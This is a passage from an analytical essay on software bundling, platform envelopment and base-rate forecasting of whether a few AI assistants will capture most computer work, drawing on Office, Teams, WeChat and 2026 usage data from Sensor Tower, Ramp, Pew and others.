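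The cost of serving each additional user or order is a large part of the difference between Teams and Uber. Another Teams user costs Microsoft little, so it could include Teams with every Office subscription. Uber has to pay a courier for every meal, so it can't include dinners with taxi rides on the chance that some riders will want them. Instead, it bundles discounts and delivery benefits in Uber One. The cost of a long task for one of OpenAI's agents falls somewhere in between, which is why OpenAI limits usage.

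Varian's example also depends on Mark and Noah having opposite tastes. If Mark would pay $120 for each program and Noah $100 for each, the seller earns $400 whether it sells them separately or together. Gandal and colleagues estimated that buyers of office software in the 1990s who valued word processors highly tended to value spreadsheets highly too. The simple theory suggests that Microsoft should have gained little from its suite, but their simulations put the increase in its profits at about 75 to 80%. With opposite tastes, the increase would have been less than 50%.

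Gandal and colleagues explain that the theory assumes everybody buys, whereas many people had been buying only one program or neither. The suite brought in those with a moderately strong interest in both. According to Hardcore Software, most customers did not own both Word and Excel. At $495 each, the two together cost about a third as much as the computer. Microsoft's list price for Office was $949, less than the two programs bought separately, and Office also included PowerPoint and an e-mail program. Gandal and colleagues also found that customers valued the suite above the sum of its parts, though their main result holds without that added value.

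### How one platform absorbs another

Bundling can also help a company enter a market that a network effect protects. Normally a newcomer there needs a far better product, since users have good reason to stay where the other users are. *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, working paper 2007, journal article 2011) describes how a company with many users in one market can instead enter by adding its own version of a neighbouring product to what those users already buy.

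In 1998 RealNetworks had more than 90% of the market for streaming audio and video. Microsoft added a free media player to Windows and the matching software for broadcasters to its server system. The Microsoft player was not much better, but RealNetworks quickly lost its lead.

Suppose that out of 100 companies, 50 will pay the going price for chat software and 50 for office software, and that 25 are in both groups. A chat company sells to the 50 that want chat software. Then the office-software company starts selling its programs only in a package with its own chat program, priced at the sum of the two old prices. The 25 companies that wanted both now buy the package, and the chat company keeps only the 25 that don't want office software. Cutting its price helps little, because the customers it lost would still be paying for the chat program in the package. With half as many users, its product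 also becomes less useful because of network effects.

Three things make this strategy more likely to work:

- **Overlapping users.** If everyone who wanted chat also wanted office software, the chat company in the example could lose all its customers.
- **Shared costs.** Combining two products helps more when they can use the same parts, staff or sales effort.
- **Different tastes.** As with Mark and Noah, the seller can offer a larger discount when customers disagree about which product is worth more.

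The market for Teams overlapped unusually heavily with Microsoft's existing customers, because nearly every company that wanted workplace chat also used office software, very often Microsoft's. Microsoft added Teams to its office suite without raising the price. Uber's overlap is much smaller, since only a fifth of its customers use both rides and delivery.

Even so, this kind of attack rarely destroys its target. Eisenmann and colleagues judged the outcomes of 42 examples. The target largely disappeared in four, the attacker entered the market but the target kept its position in 30, and the attack failed in eight. They chose the examples from teaching cases and the business press, so these are not success rates, and some of their judgments later proved wrong. For example, they counted the video-rental chain Blockbuster as a successful entrant into Netflix's business shortly before Blockbuster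 went bankrupt. But the usual outcome was coexistence, and Slack and Teams have also coexisted since Teams overtook Slack.

A target can defend itself by offering its own bundle, but that can be expensive. Lotus and Novell, which then owned WordPerfect, both assembled office suites to match Microsoft's. Lotus sold over 50% more copies in 1995, but Dataquest's *Worldwide Office Suite Market Grew 57 Percent in 1995* (1996) reported that Lotus's suite revenue fell 8.6% because it had cut prices so far to keep its share.

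The attacker also has difficulties, mostly inside its own organisation. Hardcore Software describes Microsoft's Word and Excel teams in 1993 as nearly independent tribes. Some managers feared that making Excel work well with Word would produce a worse spreadsheet, and nobody thought the products could ship on the same day. Microsoft created a new unit to bring them together. A generation later, Uber's rides and delivery teams had similar doubts about a single app, and Uber kept both apps.

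The theory explains why customers buy many products from one company, but it explains much less about whether they do their work in one place. Microsoft got customers to buy their office software from one company but mostly left the programs separate.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Going Headless?* that an AI agent gives its owner a stronger position, because the user never needs to see the other programs. The owner can build its own version of a useful tool, change which tools the agent chooses first, and learn from what people ask for and which results they accept. The Model Context Protocol, a public standard for connecting agents to outside software, makes connections easier but leaves all these decisions with the agent's owner. OpenAI used this kind of control when it closed plugins in 2024.

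They also expect some things to be hard to absorb, such as an accountant's signature on an audit or the records a regulator will accept. Their argument is theoretical and applies only once people habitually start their work with the agent. Plugins never reached that point, so when OpenAI ended them, it showed control over its partners but not over their customers.

### The successes that lists of failures leave out

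Office, smartphones and ERP each brought together things that had been separate. In all three cases somebody had foreseen the general idea, but forecasters did much worse on the date, the size of the market and the winner. People who doubt that agents will replace other software often point to replacements that never happened. Bain, a consulting firm, gives an accurate but one-sided list of these: companies still run mainframes decades after networks of smaller computers were supposed to replace them, and people still work on PCs despite tablets and phones.

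INPUT's *New Generation of Integrated Software* (1985) predicted that integrated software, "in one form or another", would be standard by 1990. It meant mainly programs such as Lotus Symphony, which combined a spreadsheet, a word processor and a database in one product, and systems such as Windows that let separate programs exchange data. INPUT recognized that the first all-in-one programs had disappointed buyers, who preferred a product that did one thing well. It correctly predicted that systems like Windows would spread. But its main forecast left out the form that eventually won, a set of separate programs from one seller, and it expected no single standard to emerge.

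Suites still earned little in the early 1990s and became the largest category of office software only at the end of 1994. Around then, according to Hardcore Software, reviewers and analysts were still undecided about them, and some suspected a marketing gimmick. The Independent quoted critics who thought secretaries needed only a word processor, and Microsoft answered that 80% of users also used the presentation program. In 1995 Microsoft had 89.4% of suite revenue, by Dataquest's count, although it charged almost twice as much per copy as its rivals. Office easily passes the ten-year test. It had kept its position against Google Docs in 2010, when Eisenmann and colleagues assessed that competition, and the European Commission still considered Microsoft dominant in 2024.

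ERP had the most confident forecasters. In 1998 AMR Research, a firm that specialised in the subject, predicted that sales would grow from $14.8 billion that year to $52 billion in 2002, according to Tech Monitor. AMR later put 2005 sales at $25.4 billion, according to Baseline (2006), less than half its forecast for 2002. Sales did grow, as AMR had predicted, and by 2006 the firm thought that companies favouring one integrated suite were "clearly winning" the argument against those that bought the best program for each job.

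AMR was less sure how far the market would concentrate. It expected SAP's share to fall from 32% to 25% by 2002, but allowed that the big suppliers might instead take business from the small ones. In 2006 SAP had 43% and Oracle had 23%, after buying PeopleSoft, one of the leaders of 1998. Gartner (2014) declared the idea of one suite for all of a company's needs "dead". Companies had spent years customising their systems, which became slow and expensive to change. Gartner expected them to keep a smaller core for functions such as finance and manufacturing, and to buy other programs separately. In ERP, integrated software has therefore succeeded as a category, but any single supplier has succeeded only partly.

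Smartphones are the best example of consolidation. They almost completely replaced pocket organisers and came to serve as cameras, maps, music players and wallets, though usually through a separate app for each. Elon University's collection of early predictions records that Bill Gates described a similar device in 1995, the "wallet PC", which would be small and carry digital money and, in some models, a camera and satellite positioning. GeekWire's *The Road Ahead at 30* points out that this was twelve years before the iPhone. Gates was right about the product, but Microsoft's own phones failed.

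Professional forecasters were less successful with the phone makers, even when smartphones were already on sale. The research firm IDC had expected Symbian, the system on Nokia's phones, to lead into 2013. In March 2011 it cut its forecast for Symbian to 0.2% of the market in 2015, according to Engadget's *IDC fails to learn from previous mistakes, issues 2015 smartphone predictions* (2011). It forecast that Android would be first with around 45% and Microsoft's Windows Phone second with a fifth. In 2015 Android had over 80% of sales and Windows Phone less than 3%.

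## The base rate, and the claims about AI agents it can test

A research firm made the mistaken forecasts about Symbian and Windows Phone, but the best-known forecasts about AI agents come mostly from current or former heads of companies that sell agents. These forecasts differ, so the record of past platforms supports some better than others.

### Who has predicted what

Bill Gates made two predictions in 2023 that partly contradict each other. In May, at a conference in San Francisco, he said that one company would create a personal agent that understood everything its owner did. According to Goldman Sachs, which co-hosted the event, he said people would "never go to a productivity tool again", nor to a search site or Amazon, and that the winner would collect profits that are now scattered. Fortune (2023) reported that he still saw room for several companies in generative AI as a whole.

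By November 2023, Gates no longer expected a single winner. He now expected many AI systems to compete, with no company dominating. In *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, he predicted that within five years, by November 2028, people would no longer need different apps for different tasks. Agents would replace word processors, spreadsheets, search sites and many online shops, and the businesses behind these would become one business. Taylor (2023), in *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant*, noted his view that competition would make agents very cheap.

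Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the most quoted forecast about office software on a podcast in December 2024. He described business applications as databases with "a bunch of business logic" on top, in a passage that Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?* reproduces. An expenses program, for example, stores claims and requires a manager to approve those above a certain amount. Nadella expected this logic to move into agents that could update many databases at once. Companies would then start replacing the databases too, and the applications would "collapse".

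The press shortened this to "SaaS is dead", where SaaS (software as a service) means programs that companies rent over the internet. IDC's *Is SaaS Dead?* (2025) attributes those words to Nadella, but they are not in the passage Windows Central quotes. Fisher (2024), in *Microsoft CEO*, noted that Nadella's own example was improving Excel with AI, not removing it, and quoted an investor who thought companies relied so heavily on their existing systems that the change could take years.

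Nadella sounded more cautious after Microsoft's developer conference in 2026. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026), he said the data structures under existing applications and many of the rules were worth keeping. "My general ledger better be a general ledger," he said. Software companies would have to separate these parts from their screens and menus and sell them in new combinations. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he said software was "alive". Microsoft sells both the old applications and the new agents, so it gains most if agents use its applications and customers pay for both.

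An internal OpenAI strategy document from late 2024 came to light in the American government's competition case against Google. The Verge's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be a ‘super assistant’* quotes its aim of making ChatGPT "your interface to the internet", able to help with any task that a capable person with a computer could do. This is a goal rather than a forecast, and it specifies no market share. The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* reports that the document listed search engines, browsers and even conversations with real people as long-term rivals, and warned that powerful incumbents would use their distribution to favour their own products. Microsoft had used its distribution this way against Slack.

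Others expect several companies to share the market. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2026 interview that he did not expect a monopoly and thought AI would end up like cloud computing, with "three, maybe four" companies. He argued that monopolies such as Facebook usually come from network effects, while markets with a few companies come from very high costs of entry. A newcomer would have to spend perhaps $100 billion and master several difficult skills, and its entry would lower everyone's profits.

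Amodei was describing what economists call a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few companies each decide how much to sell. Suppose an extra customer costs nothing to serve, and demand falls steadily from 100 customers at a price of $0 to none at $100. A monopolist would charge $50. Three equal competitors would charge $25 and still make a profit, while many competitors would push the price close to zero. Anthropic would be one of the three or four companies, so the forecast is favorable to it. Amodei also said the forecast could fail if AI models could build other models by themselves, because the high cost of entry might then disappear.

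Catalini, a researcher at MIT, expects a wider spread. He argues that owners of railways, power stations and steam-engine patents rarely kept most of the value their technology created. It went to companies that controlled something else in short supply, such as Standard Oil, which forced the Pennsylvania Railroad to give up refining. He thinks the leading labs will hold the market for the most advanced models for some time, but that many specialised systems will compete in most industries.

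### Three separate claims

"A few AI agents will capture most work" combines three claims:

- **One winner:** a single assistant has most of the users.
- **A few companies:** about three companies hold most of the use of assistants.
- **Replacement:** assistants replace most separate software and do most of the work.

The forecasters disagree mostly about the first two:

| Forecaster | One winner | A few companies | Replacement |
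|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, May 2023 | Yes | No view given | Yes |
| Gates, November 2023 | No | No, many competitors | Yes, by November 2028 |
| OpenAI, late 2024 | ChatGPT, as a goal | No view given | Help with any computer task, as a goal |
| Nadella, December 2024 | No view given | No view given | Yes for business applications, no date |
| Amodei, 2026 | No | Yes, three or four | No view given |
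| Nadella, 2026 | No | No | In part, with data and many rules kept |
| Catalini, 2026 | No | Only for the most advanced models | No view given |

One winner would be an extreme form of concentration, while replacement would be consolidation, so either could happen without the other.

The past cases help judge the claims about one winner and about replacement, because the ten-year test is whether one platform took more than half of an activity. They are of little use for the claim about a few companies, because the test doesn't measure the combined share of the three largest suppliers. Three suppliers had more than 85% of company portal sales in 2007, and two had about two-thirds of the ERP market in 2006, but nobody has collected such figures for every case, so they don't give a base rate.

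The cases are also a poor match for Amodei's reasoning, which depends on high costs of entry. In 2000 more than 100 companies, most of them small, sold portal software. Cloud computing and car making are better comparisons. Catalini counts more than 700 American entrants in car making, of which three big companies and a few independents survived by 1941. But these are single examples that each writer picked to make a point. A fair test would need a full list of industries with very high entry costs.

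### Forecasting from past cases

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and ignore the statistics of the past. They take an "inside view", forecasting from plans and scenarios for the case at hand, and their forecasts are usually too optimistic.

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, illustrated this with one of his own projects. He and a group in Israel were developing a school course in judgement and decision-making. Each member privately estimated how long it would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert in the group how similar teams had fared. The expert, whose own estimate had been as short as everyone else's, recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The group carried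 on and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the course.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turned this "outside view" into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out how often each outcome occurred, and places the new project within that range. In the transport projects Flyvbjerg had studied, railways cost 45% more than forecast on average and carried 51% fewer passengers than forecast. Some forecasters fooled themselves, while others deliberately exaggerated to win approval. An outside view guards against both because it doesn't depend on what the forecaster believes or wants. This is useful for AI agents because several of the forecasters are also raising money to build them.

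### The arithmetic

Suppose a class contains *n* past cases and *k* of them succeeded. The obvious estimate is *k* divided by *n*, but it works badly for small classes. Nine failures out of nine would give a tenth case no chance at all. A standard correction assumes that, before any cases are known, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The estimate is then:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no successes in nine cases, the estimate is 1/11, or 9%. Under the same assumption, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Three more cases, all successful, would raise the estimate to 4/14, or 29%.

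The comparison of past cases contains eight forecasts with a deadline, and none clearly came true on time. Adding one success and one failure to that count gives an estimate of 10%, with an upper bound of 28%. If Lotus Notes did reach 40 million users by 2000, the estimate rises to 20%. Counting Microsoft Office's late success as well raises it to 30%. Gartner's forecast about super-apps is not due until 2027, but leaving it out only changes the 10% to 11%.

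This is the figure to compare with Gates's deadline of November 2028, the only date any of these forecasters gave for replacement. Gates has a mixed record with dates. He foresaw the smartphone but predicted the end of products like Notes far too early, and he wrote in a 2023 essay that he had been thinking about agents for nearly 30 years.

Seventeen platform cases are old enough to score. ChatGPT is still pending, and the forecast about super-apps worldwide wasn't about a single platform. Four of the 17 passed the ten-year test or are on course to: WeChat, Microsoft Teams, Microsoft Office and Android. The estimated base rate is 5/19, or 26%, with an upper bound of 44%. This is a rough starting point for judging the claim that one assistant will win.

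Most of the winners fail the harder test of replacement, since people with Office, Teams or a smartphone still use separate programs for most jobs. Only WeChat brought the services of many companies into one app that people used instead of separate ones. One success in 17 gives an estimate of 2/19, or 11%. WeChat's success is provisional, and without it the estimate is 5%. Counting smartphones as a second success, because they replaced cameras, maps and music players, raises the estimate to 16%.

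### How the choice of cases changes the answer

These percentages are less precise than they look, because the formula treats the cases as independent, like coin tosses, but some share a company that influenced the result. Microsoft helped decide the outcome for Notes, company portals, Slack, Teams and Office. Facebook was behind both Workplace and the Messenger bots.

Some of the failures were also unavoidable, because only one product can hold more than half of a market. Once Teams had won workplace chat, Slack had to fail. The one-winner claim is about whether any assistant will win, not which one, so it is fairer to count markets than products. The 17 platforms competed in about 11 markets, if Wave, Slack, Workplace and Teams count as one market and Uber, PayPal, X and Revolut as another. Four of the 11 produced a winner. Adding one success and one failure to the count gives 5/13, or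 38%.

People also remember platforms selectively. Lists of failed predictions usually leave out Office, smartphones and ERP, and without those three the count is two successes in 14. But the comparison here also leaves out many obscure failures. For example, it puts all the companies that sold portal software in a single row. Counting each company separately would make the success rate per product tiny, but would hardly change the number of markets.

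The base rate depends most on what kind of thing we take an AI assistant to be. If it is a new general way of using computers, the closest precedents may be the web browser, web search and the smartphone. All three succeeded. Almost everyone uses them, and one product came to hold more than half of each market (Chrome, Google Search and Android). Under Laplace's rule of succession, three successes in three cases give a base rate of 4/5, or 80%.

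That figure is worthless as a forecast, because each case was chosen for having succeeded. A fair reference class must also include consumer portals, company portals, Slack, voice assistants and Messenger bots, which all promised to be a general way into everything else and failed. Adding those five and WeChat, which succeeded, gives four successes in nine cases, or 44%.

| Cases counted | Number | One winner | Replacement |
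|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 17 | 4 successes, 26% | 1 success, 11% |
| Markets | 11 | 4 successes, 38% | 1 success, 15% |
| General ways of using computers | 9 | 4 successes, 45% | 1 success, 18% |

The winners in the last row did not replace most other software. A browser opens other companies' websites, a search engine sends people to them, and a phone runs other companies' apps. An assistant could therefore become the place where most people start while they keep using mostly the same programs.

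In a 2023 interview quoted by Conversable Economist (2023), Kahneman advised using more than one reference class and thinking again if they disagree. The three classes here roughly agree on a low rate of replacement, but their rates for one winner range from 26% to 45%. The count of markets, at 38%, deserves the most weight because it is the only one that doesn't treat Slack's defeat by Teams as evidence against a winner. The agreement on replacement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three classes include the same single success, WeChat.

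### When the technology is new

Critics of the outside view have a good point about new technologies. The forum LessWrong summarises a dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson thinks forecasts about the distant future should also start from similar past cases. Yudkowsky replies that the experiments supporting this method used very similar cases, such as students predicting when they would finish their Christmas shopping. One Christmas is much more like the next than the invention of the internet is like the invention of agriculture. People with different views can therefore each choose the past cases that suit them, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis".

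Flyvbjerg accepts part of this. He writes that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent, and that it is harder to choose a reference class for new technologies. Most of his evidence comes from railways, roads and bridges, which engineers had built many times before. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use the term for many kinds of reasoning besides counting similar cases, and that it is easy to abuse. He recommends that they drop the term and say exactly what they are doing.

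The dispute about AI agents is a good example of reference class tennis. Catalini compares AI with steam and railways, Amodei with cloud computing, and a sceptic with Google Wave. Gates anticipated the sceptic in his essay, acknowledging that users had not taken to earlier personal assistants and recalling Clippy, the animated helper that Microsoft put in Office and later dropped. He answered that agents would be "dramatically better". That is an inside view, and Kahneman's curriculum group would have said something similar about its course. But products sometimes are dramatically better, and a forecaster in 2006 who judged the smartphone by the record of pocket organisers would have failed to predict its success.

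A difference between AI agents and earlier platforms should change the estimate only if it removes a cause of the earlier failures. Agents remove some of those causes because they understand language better and can use ordinary websites. But many people still have something good enough for simple tasks, and a rival can still add its own agent to a product its customers already buy. A better agent gives people more reason to switch for long, tedious jobs, but it is little protection against such a rival, as OpenAI recognised in its strategy document.

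New evidence can therefore adjust the base rate without replacing it. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman compares this to guessing a woman's height. The guess starts at the city's average and rises on news that her son is the centre on his school basketball team. He also admits that the forecast for his own project was accurate by luck, and says a well-chosen reference class gives only a rough idea of the answer.

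Counting platforms, the odds are 5 to 14 that one assistant wins and 2 to 17 that assistants replace most separate software. Suppose new evidence, such as fast growth in the use of agents, is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. The odds then triple, to 15 to 14 for one winner, or 52%, and to 6 to 17 for replacement, or 26%. To make replacement more likely than not, the evidence would have to be more than eight and a half times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. User growth would probably fall short of that, because Slack and Teams also gained users quickly while companies kept adding separate programs. A sustained fall in the time people spend in other software would be much stronger evidence, because none of the workplace products caused one.

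## Evidence from 2026 on whether AI agents break the pattern

By late 2026, several companies were measuring how many people use AI assistants, which businesses pay for them, and what other software those people and businesses still use. Most of these companies sell related products, and their measures differ, but their figures allow a first check of the claims that one assistant will win, that a few companies will share the market, and that assistants will replace most other software.

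### ChatGPT's share depends on the measure

*State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), from the app-data firm Sensor Tower, estimates that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek took nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. But it also estimates that ChatGPT's share of users fell below half for the first time in March. By the end of May, ChatGPT's share was 46.4%, against 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). ChatGPT's share had been 65.3% in December 2024, according to Digital Applied (2026).

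The 90% figure covers three companies and measures time in phone apps, while the 46% figure covers one company and measures the number of people using it on phones and websites. Sensor Tower counts someone who uses ChatGPT on both a laptop and a phone only once, but it apparently counts someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini once for each. ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users in May, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Dividing each number by that assistant's share gives about 2.4 billion, which looks like the sum of all the assistants' users.

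That kind of share can fall without anyone leaving. If 100 people use only ChatGPT, it has 100% of users. If 50 of them start using Gemini as well, the combined user count becomes 150 and ChatGPT's share drops to 67%. Some of the decline in ChatGPT's share probably comes from people adding a second assistant.

In February 2026, 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Microsoft's Copilot, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). The shares for the seven chatbots in the survey add up to 116%, but only about half of adults used any chatbot, according to Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Chatbot users therefore used more than two on average, and nearly nine in ten used ChatGPT. Pew doesn't sell AI or data about it, but its question counts occasional users the same as daily ones.

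People also use ChatGPT more heavily than its rivals. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) gives about 215 minutes per user per month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. If those averages hold for all their users, ChatGPT has about 71% of the time people spend with the three. Two later estimates start from traffic data from Similarweb, a web analytics company. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) includes phone apps, while Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) covers only websites.

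| What is counted | Date | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|
| Users of all assistants, added together (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46% |
| Website visits to seven chatbots (Momentic) | October 2026 | 57% |
| Website and app sessions with six chatbots (EconoTimes) | September 2026 | 81% |
| American chatbot users who use ChatGPT at all (Pew Research Center) | February 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Visits, sessions and time spent are better measures than user counts for the ten-year test. ChatGPT still clearly leads the assistant market on these measures.

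ChatGPT's position is less secure than WeChat's was at the same age, because people who delete ChatGPT lose some saved conversations but don't lose touch with friends, as they would if they deleted WeChat. Huang reports that Americans' uninstalls of ChatGPT rose to about 200% above the app's average in one week of March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the Department of War. Anthropic had turned down a partnership with the department, and for five days more people downloaded Claude than ChatGPT. ChatGPT then regained the lead in daily downloads, but by a smaller margin.

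Google can also put Gemini in front of Android owners, much as Microsoft put Teams in front of Office customers. Huang attributes part of Gemini's growth to its place in Android, which runs most of the world's phones.

### Businesses that pay for two assistants

Ramp sells corporate cards and expense-management software, so it can see which AI companies its customers pay. Each month it measures the share of businesses that paid OpenAI, Anthropic or another AI supplier. Its sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The sample leans towards technology companies and misses large firms that manage spending through providers such as American Express (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). It also misses employees who use free versions. Ramp sells tools for monitoring AI costs, so it benefits when companies worry about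 their AI bills.

In January 2026, 16% of these businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year before, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, considered whether Anthropic was growing because businesses were leaving OpenAI for it, because OpenAI's customers were adding it, or because companies new to AI were choosing it first. If many were leaving OpenAI, it should have had a higher cancellation rate than Anthropic, but each was losing about 4% of its business customers a month. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, so most had added a supplier rather than switched.

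Losing 4% of customers a month is still considerable. If none of them came back, a company would lose about 39% of its customers in a year.

Anthropic passed OpenAI in April, when 34.4% of businesses used Anthropic and 32.3% used OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026). Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had hardly changed. The latest figures, for October, are 44.8% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026). Much of the rise since April may not be real growth, because both shares were already more than seven points higher by June in Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). That jump suggests that Ramp changed its method or sample. Anthropic leads in both sets of figures.

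In October, the two companies' shares added up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both companies. That is about half of all the businesses that paid for AI. Some of the increase in this overlap since January may again come from the change in method, but the overlap is clearly not shrinking.

Businesses have mostly added cheaper suppliers to the ones they already pay. In June, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used platforms offering many models, including Chinese and open ones that companies can run cheaply. Of the businesses using these platforms, 93% also paid Anthropic and 86% also paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok assistant, had 6.3% of businesses as customers in October, up 2.2 percentage points in one month. Kharazian expects a three-way race, which would be close to Dario Amodei's forecast of three or four companies.

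Similarly, Okta found that in June 2026 most of the more than 20,000 organisations with its sign-on software used more than one AI platform. Its data is again biased towards companies with many suppliers, and its definition of an AI platform is broad. It includes Microsoft 365, so a company with Office and ChatGPT counts as having two even if nobody uses Microsoft's AI features. On the other hand, Okta leaves out companies that reach AI models through cloud providers.

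Okta's figures also show how large the old suites still are. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the number of Okta customers in March and in monthly users in April, yet it had less than half as many customers as Microsoft 365 and less than a tenth as many monthly users. Some Microsoft 365 users presumably use it only for e-mail and Word, but Microsoft can reach all of them with its own assistant.

### Whether people use fewer apps

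In January 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that mobile app use would fall by 25% by 2027, because people would ask assistants to do many of the things they did in apps. It didn't say whether it meant time, downloads or the number of apps, or which year it was counting from. Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* (2026) measured all three for 2025, and all three rose:

| App use worldwide | 2025 | Change from 2024 |
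|---|---|---|
| Total time | 5.3 trillion hours | +3.8% |
| Time per user per day | 3.6 hours | +1.1% |
| Apps used per person per month | 34 | +5.4% |
| Downloads | 149 billion | +0.8% |

The figures for time and apps per user exclude China, and the other figures exclude the independent Android app stores there. Apps were downloaded 37.6 billion times in the third quarter of 2026, 0.1% more than a year earlier, according to Sensor Tower data in 吳 (2026), *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*. Daily time in apps would have to drop from 3.6 hours to about 2.7 to meet Gartner's forecast.

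Assistants have grown very fast without taking much time from other apps. People spent 48 billion hours in AI apps in 2025, about 3.6 times as many as in 2024, according to *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* (2026). That was under 1% of all app time, and time in other apps rose by about 3%. Sensor Tower expected 36 billion hours in AI apps in the first half of 2026, so their share has risen since, but probably only to between 1% and 2%.

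As with Siri, time spent with assistants may understate how much app use they replace, because a quick request can save a long visit to an app. But people are not using or downloading fewer apps either. The best sign of replacement is that shopping apps lost both downloads and time in 2025. Sensor Tower's *Boosted by Gen-AI Services, Consumers Spent More Money in Apps than Games* (2026) attributes this partly to slower growth at the discount shops Temu and SHEIN. Restaurant and food-delivery apps grew by 14%, although ordering dinner is a standard example of what an agent could do.

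Gartner's forecast will probably fail, as its forecasts about voice assistants did. ChatGPT has become very successful, but as one more app alongside the others. In the third quarter of 2026 it passed TikTok to become the world's highest-earning app by app-store spending. It hasn't displaced even its closest competitor, since 95% of its users still use Google, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*.

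### What agents can reach, and who can refuse them

Unlike Alexa or a company portal, an agent doesn't need other companies to build anything for it, because it can use the same screens people use. Its software takes a screenshot, the AI model decides where to click or what to type, and the software carries out that step. This repeats until the task is finished.

Agents can also use standard connectors, which are faster and less likely to fail. A program's owner publishes a list of the actions the program accepts, and any agent that follows the same standard can perform them, whether it comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else.

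But a company can also try to keep agents out. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent could shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and quickly got around a technical block. Perplexity replied that the agent acted for the customer and so had the customer's permission.

In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The judge considered Amazon likely to show that Perplexity's AI agent needed Amazon's permission, as well as the customer's, to enter a customer's password-protected account, and ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of those accounts. An appeals court put the order on hold that month, and neither ruling decided the case.

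Amazon has good commercial reasons to object. It earns money from advertisements shoppers see while browsing, and it has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. Refusing outside agents has probably cost it little so far. Walmart and Target, which work with AI assistants, got just over 1.5% of their visits from them, according to Huang. Amazon's share was lower, partly because it limits the automated programs that read its pages.

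WeChat's response to an outside agent was quicker. In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a phone whose assistant, Doubao, could read the screen and tap buttons in other apps. Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out or warned them about an unusual login after the assistant operated it. Tencent said it had done nothing special and that the assistant had probably triggered its existing security checks. ByteDance turned off the assistant's control of WeChat, and soon restricted it in financial apps and some games.

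Tencent may well have been telling the truth, because software that taps buttons by itself looks much like fraud. Either way, it closed WeChat, the most successful super-app, and the millions of mini-programs inside it to a rival's agent while developing its own assistant for the app.

Agents can therefore most easily reach companies such as OpenTable, which were already willing partners. Amazon and Tencent, which handle a large part of people's shopping, messaging and payments, have the same reason to refuse as DoorDash had with Uber's app. But an agent can try to place orders on a company's website even if the company refuses, which Uber could not simply do with DoorDash. Courts will have to decide how far agents may go.

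Agents face fewer obstacles in offices. An employer that pays for accounting software can usually ask the supplier to let an agent use it, and switch to another supplier if the answer is no. Suppliers can still charge extra for access or favour their own agents.

### Work that agents already do

Programming provides the best evidence that agents could do what earlier platforms did not. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in October. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly tell Claude what to write and check the result instead of writing code line by line.

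None of the earlier platforms took over so much of a skilled job. Anthropic sells Claude, its engineers know the product unusually well, and the amount of code is a poor measure of its value. But the figure would have to be far too high for Claude's share of the code to be below half.

It is less clear how much other software the agent replaced. Anthropic's engineers probably spend far less time typing in a code editor, but the company still needs programs to store, test and run what Claude writes. Its work is also very different from that of a hospital or a hotel.

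METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a broader measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and METR finds that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year.

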